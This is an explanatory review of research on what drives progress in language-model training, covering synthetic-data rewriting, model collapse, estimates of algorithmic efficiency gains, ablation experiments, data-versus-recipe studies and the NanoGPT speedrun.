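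Roberts and colleagues provide the best evidence that rewriting is more than distillation. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite those tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. The new model beat the best run on the original text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. The rewriter had learned from no other text, apart from whatever taught it the new formats. However, the 3-billion-parameter runs on the original text got worse after three passes, and stronger regularisation might have narrowed the gap.

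### Model collapse

These experiments use model-written text for a single round of training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues tested many rounds. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse. A model writes only a finite sample, so some rare words, facts and styles will be missing by chance, and the next model can't learn them. Each model also learns its training text imperfectly and passes on its mistakes.

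Even a toy model that only copies frequencies shows the effect. Suppose a phrase appears in one human sentence out of 1,000, and each training set has 1,000 sentences. The chance that the first set lacks the phrase is 0.999^1000, or 37%. The table compares two labs, one that replaces its text every round and one that keeps all its text and adds more. It lists the error in each model's estimate of how common the phrase is, relative to the first model's error.

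| Training sets so far | Phrase lost, if each set replaces the last | Phrase lost, if the lab keeps every set | Typical error, replacing | Typical error, keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (human text) | 37% | 37% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 53% | 37% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 73% | 37% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 84% | 37% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 91% | 37% | 4.5 | 1.3 |

If each set replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of variance. If the lab keeps everything, the tenth set is a tenth of the text, so its random error has a tenth of the effect and adds a hundredth as much variance. The total variance is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

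Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) made this reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. They proved a similar bound for linear regression, then trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Loss rose when synthetic stories replaced the originals but not when they were added to the originals. Labs do keep their old text, so this second setup is closer to their practice than the *Nature* experiment. Keeping the old text is not a complete defence, because the pool and the compute needed to train on it grow every round. New web pages also already include text written by models.

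According to Kang's paper, Dohmatob and colleagues claim that even 1% synthetic text can cause collapse. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of this with rewrites. In their fits, every mixture of synthetic and web text had a lower loss floor than web text alone. They do think the poor results with textbooks fit the pattern that collapse theory predicts, but a simpler explanation is that textbooks written from keywords don't resemble the test text.

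A milder loss of variety can appear after one round. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models for 10,000 mathematical rewrites each, and 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with "Problem:". SmolLM2 followed instructions less reliably, and in a smaller sample only 68% of its rewrites had complete solutions. But its output was much more varied, and models trained on it did better.

### Data or compute

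Rewriting needs source text, compute and a prompt. In the experiments above, changing the prompt made a difference of up to 3.5 points, while using a rewriter 27 times larger made almost no difference. The source pages mattered less when the other half of the training text was good. Rewriting also adds little compute for a frontier model. If a lab rewrites all its text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the compute formula gives an extra 6.8 billion operations per token, about 2% of the 300 billion needed to train a model with 50 billion active parameters. The true increase in chip time is probably larger, because chips often run less efficiently when they generate text. Even so, rewriting with a small model is best described as a better method of using data.

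Distillation is different because training the teacher also takes compute. At 10^22 FLOP, the model that Roberts and colleagues trained with 32% rewrites had an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained on the same number of human tokens. Only the text differed, so an analyst who looked only at these two models could credit the whole improvement to data. But training the teacher, SmolLM2, took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, eleven times as much as training the new model, and an analyst who counted that would credit much of the improvement to compute.

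When a lab rewrites a fixed body of text with a model as large as the one it is training, it is again mostly adding compute. By the same formula, rewriting all of the text adds two-thirds to the compute needed for training, and each further version of a page adds more. The rewriting makes the same facts easier to learn but adds no new information about the world.

If all synthetic text counts as data, data will remain a main driver of progress almost by definition, since a lab can always use more chips to generate more tokens. If it counts as method or compute, only human text can support the case for data, and the training sets of leading open models stopped growing in 2025. This choice matters for Millidge's comparison of Llama 2 and Qwen3, because some of Qwen3's training data was synthetic, and the compute used to produce it went into the models that wrote it.

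## Statistical estimates of progress in training efficiency

Researchers can also estimate efficiency gains from models that labs have already released, without training any themselves. If a 2023 model scores as well as a 2021 model that took ten times the compute, something other than compute must have improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for measured inputs.

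### One formula for the models of 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Its newest models date from 2023, so the result is now historical. Ho's team collected over 400 models and could use 231 of them. For each, they needed the publication date, parameter count, amount of training text and perplexity on one of three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank.

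They took the Chinchilla formula and multiplied model size and text by factors that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which labs get more out of each parameter and each token. The formula leaves out the floor E because the team couldn't estimate it well from these data. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

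The published constants for their preferred version give a g_N of about 0.06 and a g_D of about 0.90. Since compute is 6ND, the two rates add, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year even if labs buy no more chips. The team's headline figure is a median, and it is slightly faster, with the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halving every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho uses updated data and gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

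Almost all of the gain in this fit comes from g_D, but Ho thinks this is weak evidence that data drives progress, because the intervals are very wide and small changes to the fitting sometimes moved most of the gain to g_N. The g_D term also doesn't separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms.

Growth in compute still contributed more than efficiency did. The team extrapolated that between 2014 and 2023, better methods and data had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Together they multiplied effective compute by about 22 billion. Growth in compute accounted for 6 of the 10.3 powers of ten in that increase, or 58%.

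The team also used Shapley values to divide up the improvement between particular pairs of models. This method averages the effect of each change over every possible order of adding the changes. The LSTM in the table is an older type of network, and the transformer is the design that nearly all large language models now use.

| Comparison | Bigger model | More text | Better efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
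| Simple network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Simple network (2012) to GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |

Across all the pairs, scaling accounts for an estimated 60% to 95% of the improvement. Scaling here includes more text as well as more compute, so this range doesn't show that compute matters more than anything else, though people often cite it as evidence of that. From the 2018 transformer to GPT-3, more text accounts for over a third of the improvement, five times as much as efficiency.

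### Estimates from newer models

Later studies mostly use benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

In this formula, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share a recipe, and only three families had enough data, all from Meta, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

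The estimate is sensitive to k because the formula divides by it. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives an efficiency gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives 20 times a year. A lower k means that extra compute appears to help less, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to the training recipe. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year.

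Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed a larger sample of 809 models released from late 2022 to early 2025. They excluded reasoning models and used one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They regressed each model's score on its compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.789, and release in the last of three periods rather than the first raised them by 0.692. The progress shared across developers was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the annual multiplier is roughly 3.4. However, the whole gain had already appeared by the middle period, so it is misleading to treat this as a steady rate.

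The split of gains for the best models resembles the one from 2024. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. According to the regression, compute alone would have raised them by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and the difference between the two developers by 0.3. The remaining −1.3 is specific to the two models and reflects that GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts for its compute.

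In a review for Epoch AI, Ho concludes from estimates like these that training efficiency improves severalfold each year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess is not firm. In one of his examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies a two- to fivefold gain each year.

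Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, averages four estimates and gets a lower figure, a factor of about 2.5 per year. Half the weight in that average goes to the falling cost of running models, which he needs for a different question, and one of the four estimates comes from image recognition.

### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimate in Ho's review is from a December 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher. Scher asked how quickly labs can reproduce a capability that some model already has. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. Within each group, he selected each model that reached that level with less training compute than any before it, and fitted a line through those models. On the median line, training compute fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to levels with better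 data showed a fall of nearly 60 times a year. His overall guess was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Estimates from individual lines varied implausibly widely, from 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 times at another. Ho gives an example of how this happens. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would be a factor of 244 million a year, but the two labs had just used different amounts of compute to train similar models.

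One critic argued that a few inefficiently trained models drove the whole result, naming Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people think used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some capability level, the next ordinary model to reach it looks like a large gain in efficiency. Scher reran the analysis without those two models, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models didn't drive the result but still thought such a wide spread of slopes showed the method to be unreliable. The data do suggest that catch-up progress is faster than 3 times a year, but the estimates vary too much to distinguish 10 from 60.

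Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier (building a model more capable than any before it). A lab that is catching up knows the goal is achievable, may have read how others reached it, and can train on the outputs of a stronger model, which a lab at the frontier does not have. To measure a frontier lab's progress, researchers would have to train a model with an older recipe and today's compute for comparison, and nobody pays for such a run.

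In a single dataset, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, while the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. The 50-fold fall would be a poor guide to what drives the performance of the best models.

| Estimate | Models | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
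| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025 | About 3.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | 6 times |
| Epoch AI's review, best guess | Recent models | 10 times |
| Scher, catching up only | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

### Labs differ, and many hide their compute

The 2024 formula assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can distort the result. If a lab with excellent methods collects less text because it can beat its rivals without more, models trained on little text will look surprisingly good. Fitting the formula to these models then underestimates the effect of text and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time, which overstates progress. If the labs with the best methods also use the most text, the formula understates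 progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Whitfill suspects that the 2024 fit actually overstates the rate of progress. Controlled experiments put the exponent on the amount of training text at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit has 0.04. His first estimate is that the rate is about nine times too high, which would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. That correction is probably too large, because the 0.37 exponent describes only the reducible loss. The 2024 fit has no floor on the loss, so its exponent should be smaller. Ho's team tested a version with a floor and got similar exponents, but the data barely constrain where the floor is. Ho still calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

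The assumption that all labs are equally efficient is false. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much from their compute as others. Even after controlling for developer and release date, they estimate that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

Some of that spread must come from inaccurate compute figures for closed models. For GPT-4.5, the dataset uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the figure Mohri and colleagues give for the largest pretraining runs. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead, the regression's coefficient would attribute 2.2 of the 2.5 points of log-odds to compute, rather than 2.9, and GPT-4.5 would no longer look so inefficient. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when the team dropped all models with figures from that source.

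### Distilled and coached models

Distillation inflates the measured gains of small models. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If researchers count only the student's training compute, this is a gain of over 30 times. But a lab whose biggest run so far used 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to build a better model than that run produced.

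The 50-fold reduction in training compute at a modest score has the same problem. Its endpoint is NVIDIA's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP. NVIDIA made that model by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then training the smaller version on the larger one's predictions, but the FLOP figure covers only that last round of training.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them lowered the estimated gain in training efficiency only slightly, from 6-fold to 5-fold a year. This is only a limited check, because labs often don't say which of their models are distilled, and most of the recent models were probably trained on some synthetic text.

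Developers can also train for the tests, which makes a newer model look more efficient even if it is no better at anything else. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a set of competition mathematics problems. Their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5 times to 11 times, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models widened from 41 times to 186 times, which suggests that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. Ho thinks correcting for this kind of training should lower the estimates only slightly, since models generalise to some extent.

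Reasoning models further complicate the catch-up figure, which counts the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to run it. Scher checked his trend against two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model reasoned before answering, which used so many more tokens that it cost more to run. The base versions of the two models, without reasoning, performed about equally.

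### One factor for every scale

All of these estimates assume that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test. If the assumption is wrong, the error can be large. Suppose a new recipe saves half the compute at 10^21 FLOP and 95% at 10^25. A lab that adopts the recipe and scales up from the first budget to the second will see its efficiency gain grow from 2x to 20x without any further change in methods.

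There is good reason to think that the gains from better algorithms depend on how much compute is available. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress may have reduced the compute needed for training by only a factor of 20 at the scale of 10^16 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as a lab has enough compute to use them. If compute stops growing in that case, capabilities eventually stop improving too, however good the algorithms get.

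Ho raises the same doubt with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's training method would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two networks aren't very different. He suspects that most of the gain came from better data and from a few changes that help more at larger scales, though he isn't sure that these explain a millionfold gain either.

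### Dividing the gain

Suppose a lab's training compute grows 4 times a year, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite, and its efficiency improves 3 times. Effective compute then grows 12 times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similar total, conservatively estimated at 10. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms:

share of compute = ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln 3) = 1.386 / 2.485 = 56%

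Efficiency accounts for the other 44%. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows 40-fold, and the shares are 38% for physical compute and 62% for efficiency.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Share from compute | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4.4 times | 94% | 6% |
| 3 times | 12 times | 56% | 44% |
| 6 times | 24 times | 44% | 56% |
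| 10 times | 40 times | 38% | 62% |

The first row is roughly what remains of the 2024 estimate if Whitfill's ninefold correction is right. Compute and efficiency have equal shares when efficiency improves as fast as compute grows, here fourfold a year. That rate is well inside nearly everyone's error bars, so these statistics can't settle which contributed more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, which raises compute's share to 59% if efficiency improves threefold a year. Tadepalli collects three published splits, which attribute 40%, 46% and 52% to software.

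None of these splits shows data's contribution separately. If a lab follows the Chinchilla rule, it uses four times the compute to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. The 56% in the second row is then 28% from a bigger model and 28% from more text. An unknown part of the remaining 44% comes from better text, so data's total share could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. For a lab that has stopped adding text, the 28% from more text disappears, and data's contribution is only the part of the 44% that comes from better text.

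The division by logarithms also assumes that each factor would have made the same contribution without the other. If some improvements work only in large runs, a lab that stopped increasing its compute would also lose part of the efficiency gain, so the table understates the contribution of compute.

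## Experiments that separate algorithms, data and scale

Experiments can separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms, which statistical studies of finished models can't do. Two groups have tried this, and their results seem to conflict. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT traced most of the past gain in efficiency to two changes in how labs design and size their models. Patel and Han found that better text had contributed over three times as much as better model recipes.

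### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach's team tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Researchers call this an ablation experiment.

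| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position codes | Sinusoidal position codes | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 times |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05 times |

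Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network so that they don't become too large or too small. Position codes mark the order of the tokens, and the activation function is a simple non-linear step inside each layer.

Each of these changes gives less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains from newer normalisation, position codes, activation function and schedule predicts a total of 3.55 times, but when the team put all four older versions back at once, the difference was only 1.33 times, or 2.7 times by another way of reading the training curves. Swapping one part at a time therefore makes each part look more important than it was. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which might run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

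The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. The team then searched the literature for gains they hadn't tested, and estimated about 2 times from mixture-of-experts designs, about 3 times from better training text and about 1.6 times from better tokenizers. Together, these gains multiply to about 76 times, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

But the team compared very weak models. At their loss of 5.3, a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. The missing factor could come from improvements that help more in larger runs.

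### Gains that grow with compute

In this invented example, one method is worth 2 times at a small budget and 20 times at a large one.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 2 × 10^18 FLOP | 2 times |
| 10^22 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 20 times |

A small difference in slope is enough to cause this. Here, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 21% with the new method and by 17% with the old one. Cutting it by 60% takes 10,000 times the compute with the new method and 100,000 times with the old one.

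To look for such differences in real methods, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, on the same web text. With a loss floor of 1.9, their fits were:

- Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093
- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067

To reach the same loss as a transformer, an LSTM needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase. In the fits, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Most other changes barely affected the exponent. Using the four older components gave the transformer an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093. A transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent improved at about the same rate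 as one trained with AdamW.

The other gain that grew with compute came from the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. The team calculated this gain from published formulas, then extrapolated all its results to a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
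|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, sized by the 2020 scaling law | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 scaling law to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 they set out to explain. That match is weak evidence because the total is very sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. If the gap were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still agreeing at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version gives 6,930. The Chinchilla step also uses the formula's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the step gives about 2.4 instead of 3.7.

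In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" from such small runs, but he still thinks the results support the idea that gains depend on scale. A well-tuned LSTM might also do better at large budgets than the fit predicts, because researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers properly and nobody has put the same effort into LSTMs. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, which may hide some of the transformer's advantage on long text.

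If the finding is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of new inventions was two older inventions yielding larger gains as labs used more compute. In figures Forethought takes from an earlier version of the paper, efficiency improved 21,400-fold at the compute budgets labs were using by 2025, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain also came from the switch to transformers.

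Any yearly rate of progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in the compute used to train them. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because the team assumes that mixture-of-experts gives the same 2x gain at every level of compute. That assumption may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, with estimates of 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

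### Model recipes crossed with training text

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments couldn't measure the effect of better text. Patel and Han varied both the model recipe and the text, using one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections run from OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

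They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP each and ran further tests at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best one for each recipe and text collection tested. They measured how much less compute a newer recipe or collection needed to match an older one's average score on ten benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of improvements in recipes.

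The effects of recipe and text collection were mostly additive. Assigning a fixed number of points to each recipe and each text collection, then adding the two, explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. Newer text therefore raised scores by roughly as much with an old recipe as with a new one. The other 12% is a mixture of interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination was trained only once.

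The ratio depends heavily on the test. The Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and court opinions, produced much worse results than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because their benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and training on code and patents does little to help a model answer those. The Pile might have produced better results than OpenWebText on a programming test. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, so they think the figure for recipes is less certain than its error bars suggest.

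Patel and Han also warn that results from small models may overstate the value of clean text. Mohri and colleagues found that filters lost their advantage in large enough runs.

The advantage of having more text, by contrast, grows with scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText has about 9 billion, which is enough, so most of the 12-fold gain must come from quality. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need 1.8 trillion tokens, or about 200 passes over OpenWebText, so the newer collections would have a huge advantage from size alone. It therefore isn't clear whether the total value of newer data rises or falls with scale.

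### Methods that make large runs possible

Patel and Han think the main contribution of six years of work on models was to make very large runs possible, a benefit that a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure. They draw on Millidge (2026), *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling*, which argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove whatever would stop a model from getting bigger.

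One of Millidge's examples is QK norm, which controls the size of the numbers a transformer uses to decide which earlier tokens to attend to. In a large model, these numbers can grow until training becomes unstable. QK norm has little effect on a small model's loss, so it would score about 1.0 in an ablation, but a large run may fail without it. Mixture-of-experts is another example. Millidge puts the largest dense models at hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest mixture-of-experts models at about 10 trillion.

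A compute-efficiency gain is a poor measure of such methods. If the old method can't reach some level of performance with any amount of compute, the gain at that level is infinite or undefined. Millidge thinks few limits are this sharp. He describes most as inefficiencies that start small and get worse with scale, so removing them would be another gain that grows with compute.

### How both results can be right

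Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from the same collection they trained on. Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead, because their models had learned from different texts. Better training text can raise those scores without improving general prediction. If a filter removes forum posts and keeps science lessons, the model will answer more science questions correctly but may get worse at predicting forum posts. Mohri and colleagues cite Saada and colleagues (2025), who found that filtering with a quality classifier can improve benchmark scores without lowering loss on high-quality text.

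The studies also cover different inventions. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they don't measure the move to transformers, the largest gain in the MIT results. They also chose the best model size for every combination, which gives the old recipes the benefit of the Chinchilla rule. With both changes excluded, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 1.33 to 2.7 times from newer transformer components, and Patel and Han found a gain of 3.7 times from newer recipes. Where their years and methods overlap, the two groups largely agree that small models gained little from better recipes.

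### The argument that most algorithmic progress is data progress

Millidge proposed a similar experiment to Patel and Han's in 2025 and said he would bet that the datasets mattered more. Patel and Han's results support his prediction at the scale they tested. Millidge also cites labs' spending on data as evidence. He estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each have yearly revenue of about $1 billion, most of it from big labs. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. This spending shows that labs expect data to be worth the money, but not how much of their progress comes from it.

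The best objection is that estimates of "algorithmic progress" measure different things. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes points out that the most widely quoted rate, a halving of the compute needed about every eight months, is based on loss on standard texts. Better training data has little effect on that loss, so it can't explain much of the rate. It could explain much more of the progress estimated from benchmarks. Some readers assumed that data accounted for the part of the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach's team couldn't explain. Alex Fogelson, one of Gundlach's coauthors, replied that the team makes no such claim.

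Millidge largely accepts another objection, that better data may mostly prepare models to do well on tests. He guesses that Llama 2 would beat the much newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but thinks nobody should care. The objection matters more if higher test scores don't carry over to real work.

The relative importance of algorithms, data and scale may also be changing. Millidge thinks core training methods hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, but that real algorithmic progress was contributing more by 2025. His examples are reinforcement learning, the Muon optimiser and DeepSeek's more compact form of attention. But Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation for gains over the year to early 2026, when training compute hardly grew.

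OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. As a rough split of this saving, Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these numbers to show that his account is plausible, and he says he has no experience of training language models. Data is the largest factor, but it makes up only a third of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

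### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some of the best evidence on methods alone, because all contestants have to use the same text. They compete to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time on eight H100 chips.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the contest's starting training time, in early 2024, at 45 minutes. Contestants cut it to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. In June 2026, Yiping Wang reported a record of 77.34 seconds by Recursive, a group that uses AI to do AI research. Training had become 35 times faster without better text or a larger model.

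The 35-fold gain came in small steps. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The gain was spread over at least that many records, so each contributed less than 5% on average. In the MIT results, by contrast, two changes account for almost all of the gain.

The 35-fold gain is also far larger than the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found for model recipes. Part of the difference is that the contest started from a 2019 design, so contestants could begin by adding methods invented since then. Averaged over the seven years since GPT-2, the gain is 1.66 times a year, compared with Patel and Han's 1.24. The contest also measures training time, so faster code counts as a gain. Byrnes notes that one record time fell by 9% because of an upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, the software used to train the model.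 And contestants can tune everything for one small model and one target, which no lab can do with a frontier run.

METR warns that training a model this small may have little in common with training one a thousand times larger. The gain from a better optimiser, for example, can shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers, several of which were reputed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. After careful tuning, the best group, which includes Muon, was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

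A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), recovered some of the lost advantage with a version of Muon that keeps the overall size of the model's parameter matrices fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, it needed roughly 20% to 30% less training text than AdamW would, and the advantage grew with longer training. With 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, it reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that AdamW would need about twice as much text to close that gap. However, the team chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

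Labs have the same trouble with ideas from small experiments. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many of them "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

### Why credit has no single correct division

Suppose a lab moves from the old method at 10^18 FLOP to the new method at 10^22 FLOP, using the invented example above. The old method would have needed 2 × 10^23 FLOP to do as well, so the total gain is 200,000 times. The method's share of that gain depends on whether the lab changes the method or the compute first.

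| Order of the changes | Gain from the method | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| New method, then more compute | 2 times | 100,000 times |
| More compute, then new method | 20 times | 10,000 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the method gets 6% of the credit in the first row and 25% in the second. The lab ends up with the same model either way, so no experiment could show that either figure is the correct one.

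Patel and Han's results have the same problem. The separate gains of 12.0 times from text and 3.7 times from the recipe multiply to 44, but changing both together gave only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Suppose both separate figures start from the 2019 recipe and text. If the text changes first, it gives a gain of 12.0 times and the recipe adds a factor of only 1.25, so data accounts for 92% of the combined gain on a log scale. If the recipe changes first, it gives 3.7 times and the text adds a factor of 4.1, which reduces data's share to 52%. Some of the mismatch may be noise, but the near-additive effects on scores don't rule out a real one, because a benchmark point isn't worth the same amount of compute at every level.

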